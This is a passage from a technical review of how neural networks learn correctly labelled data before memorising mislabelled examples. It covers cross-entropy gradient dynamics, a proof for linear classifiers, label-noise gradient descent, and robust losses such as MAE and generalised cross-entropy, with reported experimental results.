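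To fit a picture of a deer mislabelled "cat", the network has to rely on details peculiar to that picture. Only that picture consistently moves the weights in the required direction, and it does so once per epoch. Other images with arbitrary labels move the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel out. Fitting the wrong label therefore takes many more epochs than learning what deer have in common.

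The same arithmetic explains why early learning still happens under heavy noise. At a noise rate of 80 per cent, 1,000 deer are still labelled "deer" and about 444 are given each of the other labels, so the correct label is still the most common one. In the MNIST runs with 80 per cent noise, the network predicted the true class of most mislabelled digits at epoch 5. Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier goes through early learning and then memorisation, because correct labels dominate the gradient at first and wrong labels dominate it later.

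A second experiment by Arpit and colleagues also suggests that networks learn patterns shared across real examples. On 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, they measured how strongly a small change to each training example would affect the network's average loss after further updates. Only some real digits had a large effect, but nearly all examples did when the data was random, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

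A related explanation is spectral bias, also called the frequency principle. Networks tend to fit the parts of a function that vary slowly across the inputs (low frequencies) before the parts that vary quickly (high frequencies). In a region where almost all images are deer, a nearly constant, low-frequency output fits most of the labels, but fitting a single "cat" label in the middle requires a sharp, high-frequency change. The general proofs establish this tendency but don't predict how many epochs a given network will need.

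### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

Both accounts imply that a network should learn wrong labels early if the errors are systematic. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this by changing each affected MNIST label to the next digit, so that a wrongly labelled 4 was always labelled 5. At a noise rate of 40 per cent, the network predicted the wrong label for 21 per cent of the mislabelled images after one epoch. When the same number of errors was spread evenly over the other digits, the figure was 0.8 per cent.

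Lin and Bradic also found a weaker separation with asymmetric noise. They checked which labels the network rejected in all of the first five epochs after the learning phase. On trucks and cars with 20 per cent symmetric noise, it consistently rejected the vast majority of the wrong labels. On cats and dogs with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, it consistently rejected only about a sixth. This comparison does not isolate the effect of asymmetry, because cats and dogs are also harder to tell apart and the noise rate was higher.

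### Measuring memorisation with information

The 21 per cent figure does not mean that the network had memorised a fifth of the wrong labels. It was calling many 4s "5" whether or not an annotator would have found a wrong label on them. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore calculated the memorisation ratio that would arise if the network's outputs did not depend on which images were mislabelled. This chance level was 19.4 per cent, so nearly all of the 21 per cent came from the general pattern. The corrected ratio is

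(observed ratio − chance level) / (1 − chance level) = (0.210 − 0.194) / (1 − 0.194) ≈ 0.02.

They also proposed a measure based on mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

memorisation information = I(output; supplied label | true class) / H(supplied label | true class).

The denominator H is the uncertainty about an image's supplied label when its true class is known. The numerator I is the part of that uncertainty that the network's output removes. The ratio is 0 if the output gives no information about which images of a class were mislabelled, and 1 if it reveals every supplied label.

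Suppose 40 of 100 images of the digit 4 are labelled "5". A network outputs "5" for 8 of the mislabelled images and 12 of the other 60, which is 20 per cent of each group. The memorisation ratio is 20 per cent, but the information measure is 0 because the output is unrelated to the supplied labels. If the network instead outputs "5" for 20 of the mislabelled images and none of the others, the ratio is 50 per cent and the information measure is about 0.33. A value of 0.5 on the information measure therefore does not mean that the network has memorised half of the wrong labels.

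On the MNIST training set with evenly spread errors, the measure rose to between 0.86 and 0.94 by epoch 200. Baygorrea and Gomes also applied it to test images whose wrong labels they drew after training, so the network could not have memorised those labels. On these images the measure stayed at or below about 0.03, and they attribute even this small value to a bias in estimating information from a limited sample.

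The information measure adds little when errors are evenly spread. It ranked the epochs of a run almost exactly as the memorisation ratio did (median rank correlation 0.993), and its value was close to the minimum implied by the accuracies on correct and wrong labels. It is more useful when errors follow a pattern. In the next-digit runs with 40 per cent noise, the uncorrected ratio reached 10 per cent after 1.8 epochs and the corrected ratio after 6.9, while the information measure reached 0.1 after 11.0. The simple correction therefore removes much of the problem.

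The information measure can also detect memorisation that the ratio misses. A hypothetical network that consistently output a different wrong digit for each wrong label would have a memorisation ratio of 0, although its outputs would reveal every supplied label. Both measures require the true classes, and the experiments used one type of network, two small datasets and artificial noise. If real errors depend on the image, the information measure may count a learnable pattern as memorisation.

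Baygorrea and Gomes also found that the two ways of adding symmetric noise gave different results. When they changed every training label to a wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The labels still carried information, because an image's label was never its true digit, and the network learned to avoid the true digit. When they redrew every label from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1 per cent.

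### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in arithmetic tasks. In their main task, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, after randomly changing some of the answers to wrong ones. Each update used the whole training set (full-batch training).

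The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. The difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong, and it appeared with several optimisers and in both small and large networks. Guessing would match fewer than 1 per cent of the wrong labels, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Liu and Lu offer an explanation based on gradients. Let g_c be the sum of the loss gradients over the N_c correctly labelled examples, and g_n the sum over the N_n wrongly labelled ones. For a small full-batch step, the average fall in loss per example is proportional to

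s_c = (g_c·g_c + g_c·g_n) / N_c for correct labels, and

s_n = (g_n·g_n + g_c·g_n) / N_n for wrong labels.

They found that g_c·g_n was negative at the start of training, so the two groups required partly opposite changes to the weights. But s_c and s_n were both positive, so each step reduced the loss on both groups. They argue that the loss per example can fall faster on the wrong labels because N_n is small. This fits the larger gap at low noise rates, but a small N_n also magnifies the negative term, so group size alone does not determine which rate is higher.

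They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. Each batch contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps fit those in one batch does little to fit those in the next. Most image experiments, including the MNIST runs by Baygorrea and Gomes, use small batches.

Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, using a three-layer network and full-batch training, so each epoch is a single update. The last column below shows the share of wrong labels that the network would match by chance, calculated by dividing the share of images it misclassified by nine, the number of possible wrong digits.

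| Noise rate | Epoch | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Wrong labels matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

At epoch 1, the network matched the wrong labels more often than the correct ones only because it did worse than guessing on the true classes. It matched the wrong labels about as often as chance would produce, with no clear sign that it had begun to memorise them. By epoch 2, it matched the correct labels far more often than the wrong ones. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic.

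Similar photographs usually show the same class, but in the arithmetic task the pairs (50, 60) and (50, 61) have different answers, and the network receives each number as a separate symbol with no indication of its size. At first, the correct answers look as arbitrary as the wrong ones, so the network doesn't fit them any sooner. The networks quickly reached 100 per cent training accuracy by memorising both. Accuracy on new pairs rose substantially only much later, a delay known as grokking, and it rose sooner when fewer labels were wrong. In these runs, stopping training as soon as the network began to memorise would have prevented it from learning the rule.

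## How the cross-entropy gradient comes to be dominated by wrong labels

Networks fit correct labels first partly because, early in training, every example has a similar effect on the weights and most labels are correct. As the network fits the correct labels, their share of the gradient shrinks and the share of the wrong labels grows. Both changes follow from the cross-entropy formula.

### From the loss to the weights

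The loss has two parts, −z_y for the supplied label y and log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c)). To find the effect of one logit, z_k, differentiate them separately. The first part gives −1 if k is the supplied label and 0 otherwise. The second gives exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_k. Together,

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 for the supplied label and 0 for every other class. In vector form the gradient is p − y.

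Gradient descent moves against the gradient. It therefore raises the logit of the supplied label in proportion to 1 − p_y, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. For the deer photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the gradients are:

| Class | Probability | Gradient if the label is "deer" | Gradient if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.84 | −0.16 | +0.84 |
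| Cat | 0.11 | +0.11 | −0.89 |
| Truck | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The wrong label reverses the sign of the gradient entries for both "deer" and "cat" and makes both entries much larger. No entry can exceed 1 in size, and the entry for a wrong label comes closest to 1 when the network gives that label the lowest probability.

The last layer computes each logit as z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the image. The gradient for the weights w_k is therefore (p_k − y_k)h, the error on that class multiplied by the features. For all the network's parameters together, the chain rule gives

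gradient = J(p − y),

where J, the Jacobian, records how much a small change in each parameter would change each logit. J depends on the image and the current weights but not on the label. As Liu and colleagues point out, a wrong label therefore affects an example's gradient only through the term p − y.

### A ten-class example

Suppose 20 per cent of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong. Each example raises the logit of its supplied label with strength 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives that label. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the strength is about 0.9 for every example. Suppose that later in training the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on every image, and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01 on each mislabelled image.

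| Stage | Labels | Share of data | Pull per example | Share × pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Correct | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Start | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Later | Correct | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Later | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.198 |

At the start of training, the correct labels contribute four times as much to the gradient as the wrong ones. Later, the wrong labels contribute about five times as much as the correct ones, although the number of wrong labels has not changed. This reversal happens mostly because the correct labels' contribution has fallen to an eighteenth of its original size.

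The changeover comes earlier when more labels are wrong. If the network gives the true class a probability of 1 − u and divides u evenly among the other nine classes, the two totals are equal at noise rate τ when

(1 − τ)u = τ(1 − u/9).

At a noise rate of 5 per cent, wrong labels begin to dominate the gradient when the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.95. That probability falls to 0.76 at 20 per cent noise and 0.38 at 40 per cent.

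Lu and He (2024), in *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels*, tracked the true-class entry of p − y while training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent symmetric noise. This entry is negative when the label is correct and positive when it is wrong. In the ten-class example, it would go from −0.9 to −0.05 on a correctly labelled image and from +0.1 to +0.95 on a mislabelled one. They saw the same pattern, with correctly labelled images dominating the gradient at first and mislabelled ones later.

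### The directions of the pulls

The totals in the table add the sizes of the pulls and ignore their directions. At a noise rate of 80 per cent, the total for wrong labels would be larger from the first step, at 0.72 against 0.18 for correct labels. Yet the networks that Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST with that much noise still learned to recognise most digits before memorising the wrong labels.

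*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) explains this by how gradients add up. If m examples each have a gradient of length 1, the sum has length m when the gradients all point the same way and √m when they are all at right angles to each other. For a thousand examples, those lengths are 1,000 and about 32. A small gradient step reduces the loss in proportion to the square of the length. Gradients from correctly labelled examples are closer to the aligned case, and those from randomly mislabelled examples are closer to the right-angle case.

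The 5,000 deer in CIFAR-10 illustrate this for the ten-class example. With 20 per cent symmetric noise, 4,000 keep the label "deer" and 1,000 get a wrong one. Through the features that all deer share, the correctly labelled images push the "deer" logit up with a total strength of 4,000(1 − q) and the mislabelled ones push it down with a strength of 1,000q, where q is the probability that the network gives "deer" on these images. These pushes cancel when q is 0.8. At the later stage in the table, where q is 0.95, the upward push is 200 and the downward push is 950.

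A network that used only shared features would therefore settle at about 80 per cent confidence, the share of deer with correct labels. To fit the labels any better, it has to use features that distinguish one deer from another. Liu and Lu similarly found that arithmetic networks too small, or too strongly regularised, to memorise their wrong labels often gave the true answer even for mislabelled sums, but with lower confidence. They attribute the lower confidence to the share of labels that were wrong.

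Chatterjee also measured how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss, using a network with one hidden layer and the MNIST digits. If g is the total gradient and g_w is the part from wrongly labelled examples, the share of the wrong labels is

(g·g_w) / (g·g).

This measure takes direction into account. Chatterjee shuffled the labels of 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the images, which made about 22.5, 45 or 67.5 per cent of the labels wrong. At the two lower rates, correct labels contributed more to the gradient at first, but wrong labels overtook them after a few steps. Neither group overtook the other when Chatterjee picked at random which examples to count as wrong. At the highest rate, wrong labels contributed more throughout because there were so many of them, but the network still fitted the correct labels faster. The estimates came from a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights.

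Gradient coherence explains the start of training better than the later stages. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that aligned gradients dominate only while the network misclassifies most examples. Afterwards, a small set of difficult examples has a strong influence. This set includes mislabelled examples and correctly labelled images that look unusual, so a large gradient late in training does not prove that a label is wrong.

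Human labelling errors produce the same changeover. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, trained an 18-layer residual network on the version of CIFAR-10N in which 40.21 per cent of the labels are wrong. For a sample of images, they calculated the gradient that each possible label would produce and measured how closely it aligned with the gradients of the training batches. Closer alignment makes the network's confidence in that class rise faster. On mislabelled images, the true class had the best alignment early in training, but the supplied wrong label later overtook it. The early lead could be small. On cats that annotators had labelled "dog", confidence in "cat" rose only slightly faster than confidence in "dog".

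Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many directions the gradients occupy. They calculated the last-layer gradient of each example, subtracted the average, and found the share q_k of the remaining variation that lay along each principal direction. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ q_k log q_k),

which equals 30 if the variation is spread evenly over 30 directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with half the labels wrong, the effective rank rose as memorisation began, peaked at epoch 40 and then fell. In a comparison of noise rates, the peak averaged about 29 with correct labels and 97 when 60 per cent were wrong.

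To find which examples contributed most to the effective rank of the gradients, Bathula and Joshi removed one example at a time and recalculated it. In the ResNet-18 runs, 95 per cent of the 100 examples with the largest effect were mislabelled, compared with about half of all the examples. The figure was 94.4 per cent for the human errors in CIFAR-10N. This fits the idea that each wrong label needs its own adjustment to the weights. However, the effective rank does not depend on the overall size of the gradients, and they calculated it only for the last layer.

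### A proof for a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier goes through both phases, using data that form two clusters in d dimensions. Examples of the first class come from a Gaussian distribution centred on v, a vector of length 1, and examples of the second come from one centred on −v. Both distributions have standard deviation σ in every direction. The best boundary between the classes passes through the origin at right angles to v.

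Each of the n labels has probability Δ of being redrawn at random from the two classes, so the noise rate is Δ/2. A linear classifier then trains on all n examples by gradient descent with cross-entropy. For class k its gradient is

(1/n) × the sum over examples of x_i(p_ik − y_ik).

This has the same form as in a deep network, with the input x_i in place of the Jacobian.

The theorem has two conditions. First, σ must be below some constant that depends on Δ. Second, the ratio d/n must lie between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. As n and d grow, the probability approaches 1 that there is a step T, at least of the order of one divided by the learning rate, with these properties:

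- Before step T, each update points largely towards v, and by step T the classifier identifies the true class of more mislabelled examples than it did at the start.
- Between the start and step T, the coefficients p_ik − y_ik shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

The proof of early learning relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. At the start the coefficients all have about the same size, so the gradient is close to an unweighted average of the examples, each given the sign of its label. If Δ is 0.4, 80 per cent of the examples push towards v and 20 per cent push away from it, for a net push of 0.6. The random parts of the examples point in different directions and largely cancel.

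Once the classifier has turned towards v, its output moves closer to the correct labels and further from the wrong ones, so the coefficients of the correct labels shrink and those of the wrong labels grow. The gradient begins to point at right angles to v, in directions where each example has its own random component. With enough dimensions, these components let the classifier separate the examples by their supplied labels, including the wrong ones. Gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually fits any labels that a linear boundary can separate.

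T is the first step at which the classifier's weights reach a fixed, fairly small alignment with v. By then the classifier assigns almost all the mislabelled examples to their true class, but the proof guarantees only a modest shift in the coefficients. The theorem therefore does not identify when wrong labels come to dominate the gradient. A separate argument about what happens in the limit establishes full memorisation.

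### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' NeurIPS paper called the setting highly contrived, objecting that the number of dimensions had to be very close to the number of examples, n, between 0.75n and n. That range applies when 25 per cent of labels are wrong. When 5 per cent are wrong, it narrows to between 0.95n and n.

Liu and colleagues replied that theorists often study the case where the numbers of examples and dimensions are similar. They also argued that the upper limit on dimensions is not very restrictive, because n examples never span more than n dimensions. The lower limit is a real restriction, because when there are far more examples than dimensions, a linear classifier usually cannot fit all the wrong labels, so complete memorisation does not occur.

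The reviewer also argued that a small σ makes the examples in each cluster almost identical, so it is no surprise that the majority label wins. Liu and colleagues replied that the clusters are huge. Their radius is about σ√d, which grows with the number of dimensions, while their centres stay 2 units apart. The area chair was not convinced and suspected that the proof relied on an unstated assumption that σ√d is small. The chair asked for exact assumptions but still leaned towards acceptance.

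The published version holds σ fixed as d grows, so the radius does become large. Both sides were partly right, because they were describing different directions. The clusters are narrow and far apart along v, the only direction that separates the true classes, which makes early learning easy. Small variations in all the other directions combine to produce the large radius, and they make memorisation possible. Photographs don't divide this neatly, because the features that distinguish a cat from a dog also vary a good deal within each class.

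The third objection was that the reviewer could not see in the linear model's simulation what happens in deep networks, where accuracy on mislabelled images rises and then falls. Memorisation in the simulation began almost at once. Liu and colleagues replied that the rise and fall occurred in the first few iterations, and suggested that they were faster because a linear model has no complex features to learn. The reply also cleared up a supposed gap in the proof. The reviewer then raised the score but did not withdraw the point about the size of the clusters.

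The theorem therefore shows that neither depth nor convolution is necessary for the two phases, but it does not predict how long they last in a deep network. In the linear model, each example's input fixes the direction in which that example can move the weights. In a deep network, the Jacobian changes during training, so two images that at first move the weights in similar directions may later move them in different ones.

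### Why the push continues after a label is fitted

A network fits a label as soon as that label has the highest logit, but the cross-entropy gradient is still nonzero at that point. With two classes, the gradient on the label's logit has magnitude 0.5 when the label's probability has just passed 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. It would be zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce.

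We can work out how long this takes for a single example with two classes. Let m be the logit of the supplied label minus the other logit, so that the pull is 1/(1 + exp(m)). If no other example interfered and m grew at a rate equal to the pull, exp(m) + m would increase by one per unit of time.

| Change in m | Probability of the supplied label | Units of time |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 0 | 0.7% to 50% | 6 |
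| 0 to 5 | 50% to 99.3% | 152 |
| 5 to 10 | 99.3% to 99.995% | about 21,900 |

The cross-entropy gradient is largest while the network gives the wrong label a very low probability, so the first stage is short. It takes longer in real training because correctly labelled images of the same class produce opposing gradients. These gradients shrink as the network fits those images.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that the two-class version of cross-entropy is positive for all weights, but that when a linear classifier can separate the labels, the loss can approach zero as the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the classifier's boundary meanwhile turns towards the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. It turns very slowly,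 and continues long after the training error has reached zero. When the separable data include wrong labels, the largest-margin boundary fits those too, so further training does not undo the memorisation.

The gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples can still differ at the end of training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares networks with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch. After training, mislabelled examples had clearly larger gradients than correctly labelled ones in the networks with batch normalisation. In the networks without it, the gradients of mislabelled examples were smaller and harder to distinguish from those of correctly labelled ones. The paper interprets the larger gradients as stronger memorisation. But p − y shrinks as a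 network fits a label, so a large gradient could also mean that the network has not fully fitted the label, or that batch normalisation has changed the Jacobian.

### Wrong labels that change at every step

A wrong label in a dataset pushes the network towards the same wrong class in every epoch, and these pushes add up.

Wrong labels have a different effect if the training program starts with correct labels and makes new errors at every step, a procedure theorists call label-noise gradient descent. Suppose it replaces each label with a random wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Over 100 epochs, an image of a deer will appear about 90 times as "deer" and about once under each of the nine other labels. For a given output p, the image's average gradient is p_k − 0.9 for "deer" and about p_k − 0.011 for each other class. The gradient averages zero when the network gives "deer" a probability of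 90 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The image has no lasting wrong label to memorise, and the network cannot reduce the loss to zero.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, proved that label noise gradient descent can improve predictions on new data. In their model, each input has two patches. One contains a signal that determines the class, and the other contains random noise unrelated to it. The signal is weak compared with the noise. The network has two layers, only the first of which is trained, and uses squared ReLU activations.

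Ordinary gradient descent could make the training loss arbitrarily small in this model, but the test error stayed at 0.24 or more. The network had fitted the correct labels by memorising the noise patches, which is different from memorising wrong labels. With random flips, the training loss stayed well above zero, while the test error approached zero as the number of dimensions grew large relative to the square of the number of examples.

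Once the network has fitted an image through its noise patch, the correct label produces only a small cross-entropy gradient, while a flipped label produces a large one in the opposite direction, which undoes part of the fit. Each noise patch belongs to a single image, so these reversals keep its influence from growing. The signal is common to all the images, and most of them have their correct labels at any step, so the network keeps learning it.

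Huang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10 per cent. The training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved. They also trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Label-noise training gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the amount of image noise. The proof requires a low flip rate. Label-noise training also takes more steps to reach good test accuracy than ordinary training takes to reach a low training loss.

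Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, also found that flipping 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels afresh at each step raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about 1.5 points. Their theory covers a two-layer linear network that predicts numbers, in which the random label errors make the second layer's weights oscillate. This gradually shrinks the first layer's weights, and the network can then move away from its starting point and align with the true solution. They trained the ResNet-18 without momentum or weight decay, which are both standard, so the gain might be smaller against a well-tuned baseline.

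## What happens when cross-entropy is replaced or corrected

If the imbalance in the cross-entropy gradient drives memorisation, a loss with a different gradient should change how many wrong labels the same network fits on the same data. Researchers have tried many such losses, most of them designed to make training less sensitive to label noise.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels of an example add up to the same constant, whatever the network outputs. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that symmetric noise does not change which classifier minimises such a loss, provided the noise rate is below (c − 1)/c for c classes.

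The proof takes a few lines. Let R be a classifier's average loss against the true labels. At noise rate τ, the supplied label is correct with probability 1 − τ and is each of the wrong labels with probability τ/(c − 1). The losses for the wrong labels add up to K minus the loss for the true label, which averages K − R. The average loss against the noisy labels is therefore

(1 − τ)R + τ(K − R)/(c − 1) = τK/(c − 1) + (1 − τc/(c − 1))R.

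The first term is the same for every classifier. When τ is below (c − 1)/c, the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest R also has the lowest noisy loss.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. For a softmax output it equals 1 − p_y (some papers double this), so its sum over all c labels is always c − 1. With ten classes and 40 per cent noise, the noisy loss is 0.4 + 0.56R, where R is the loss on clean labels. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition, because its sum depends on the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

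Ghosh and colleagues also tested square loss, which they applied to the softmax probabilities. The table shows clean test accuracy.

| Dataset | Loss | No noise | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST | Square loss | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
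| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square loss | 80.7% | 70.3% | 52.6% |

The theorem does not explain these results by itself. It concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, as if the training set were unlimited. In that case an unrestricted classifier trained with cross-entropy would also choose the right class, which is still the most common label. In a finite training set each image has one fixed label, and a network that fits every label with full confidence has an MAE of zero. Ghosh and colleagues do extend their result to finite samples, but only for classifiers with a VC dimension that is small compared with the number of examples, which rules out networks that can fit random labels. Square loss is not symmetric either, yet it did about as well as MAE on both image sets. (On one of their text datasets it did worse than cross-entropy.)

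### The pull of a wrong label under each loss

The gradients give a better explanation. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed a family of losses that runs from cross-entropy to MAE:

loss = (1 − p_y^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p_y^q)/q, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the supplied label. It approaches cross-entropy, −log p_y, as q approaches 0, and becomes mean absolute error (MAE) at q = 1. The gradient with respect to the supplied label's logit has magnitude 1 − p_y for cross-entropy, p_y^q(1 − p_y) for generalised cross-entropy and p_y(1 − p_y) for MAE.

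| Probability of the supplied label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three losses differ most on images whose labels the network gives a very low probability, as it does for most wrong labels after early learning, and hardly differ on images whose labels it has already fitted. In the ten-class example with 20 per cent noise, the wrong labels had about five times the total pull of the correct ones under cross-entropy. With the same probabilities, the correct labels would have about five times the total pull of the wrong ones under generalised cross-entropy, and 19 times under MAE.

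Zhang and Sabuncu explained MAE's robustness differently, saying that it "treats every sample equally". They differentiated the loss with respect to the probability p_y, which gives −1/p_y for cross-entropy and a constant for MAE. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, objected that training changes the probability only through the logits. The softmax contributes a factor of p_y(1 − p_y), so MAE puts most weight on examples with a probability near 0.5 and very little on those near 0 or 1. Both derivatives are correct, but backpropagation passes the one with respect to the logits to the rest of the network, so the objection holds.

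### Why MAE learns slowly

Mean absolute error (MAE) gives a small gradient to labels the network has not yet learned, and early in training these include most of the correct labels as well as the wrong ones. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. Its best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs with MAE was 38.29 per cent, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.92 per cent after seven epochs.

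With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient under mean absolute error (MAE) is about a hundredth of the gradient under cross-entropy. Small gradients cannot be the whole problem, because Zhang and Sabuncu used the Adam optimiser, which largely compensates for them, and Wang, Hua and colleagues report that multiplying the MAE gradient by a constant did not help. The relative sizes of the gradients probably matter more. Under MAE, an image whose label has a probability of 0.5 has about 25 times the gradient of one at 0.01, so the network keeps improving on classes it has partly learned and improves little on the rest.

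Wang, Hua and colleagues blame the opposite, arguing that MAE's weights vary too little for informative examples to outweigh the others. Their modified loss, IMAE, gives each example a weight of exp(T p_y(1 − p_y)). With T = 8, the weight is 7.4 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.01. That is a ratio of about 7, well below MAE's 25, so IMAE may work because it neglects unlearned examples less. They compared the losses on a 56-layer residual network and CIFAR-10, with 40 per cent of labels wrong:

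| Loss | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.2% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 8.1% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 93.1% | 6.5% | 81.5% |

The same network fitted most of the wrong labels with one loss and few with another, while still fitting 93 per cent of the correct ones, which is strong evidence that the gradient matters. IMAE is neither symmetric nor bounded, so a loss does not have to be symmetric to be robust in practice. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, with a wider family of noise-tolerant losses that includes the symmetric ones.

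### Generalised, truncated and corrected cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss goes further than generalised cross-entropy. It is constant when the supplied label has a probability of 0.5 or less, so those examples have no gradient. An untrained network would learn almost nothing from this loss, because it gives nearly every label a probability below the threshold. They therefore trained on all the images for the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 (80 on CIFAR-100), then dropped the images below the threshold and updated the selection every ten epochs. The method depends on early training separating the correct labels from the wrong ones.

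They also tested a correction that keeps cross-entropy but uses the known rates of each labelling error. The network predicts the true class, and the correction converts this into a probability for the supplied label:

corrected loss = −log(sum over classes i of p_i × probability that class i receives label y).

In the ten-class example, this reduces the pull of a wrong label from 0.99 to about 0.26. But the loss is still lowest when the network gives each supplied label a probability of 1, provided each label is more likely to come from its own class than from any other. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network that can memorise the training set therefore has the same optimum with or without the correction.

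The table gives their test accuracies with ResNet-34. For the first two columns, they redrew 40 per cent of the labels at random. For the last, they used the usual CIFAR-10 label-flipping procedure with a flip probability of 40 per cent, which makes 20 per cent of all labels wrong.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, redrawn | CIFAR-100, redrawn | CIFAR-10, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% |
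| MAE | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% |
| Truncated | 87.6% | 62.6% | 82.3% |
| Corrected, known error rates | 85.1% | 54.7% | 88.1% |

Generalised cross-entropy did better than cross-entropy on random errors but worse on class-dependent ones. When the error is systematic, such as "horse" for a deer, the network gives the wrong label a probability that is not very low, so the label still has a substantial effect on training. Knowing the error rates helps most with class-dependent errors.

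These figures come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so they leave out much of the damage from later memorisation. In another experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs without data augmentation and reported the final accuracy. Cross-entropy reached 62.4 per cent and generalised cross-entropy was only slightly better at 64.8, while MAE reached 74.3 and the truncated loss 79.1.

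So generalised cross-entropy delays memorisation but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the two-class calculation for a single example, raising a wrong label's probability from 0.7 per cent to 50 per cent took 6 units of time with cross-entropy. It takes about 51 with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7 and about 158 with MAE, again assuming that no other example interferes.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent example-dependent noise. With q at 0.7 or below, test accuracy rose quickly and later fell. With higher values it rose steadily but stayed low. They got better results by raising q from about 0.6 to 1.5 during training and adding a term that encourages predictions that differ from some labels late in training. Above q = 1, the loss gives more weight to examples the network already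 fits well. Many other robust losses also fall between cross-entropy and MAE. For example, *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes symmetric cross-entropy, another widely used robust loss, as a weighted average of the two.

### Symmetrised cross-entropy

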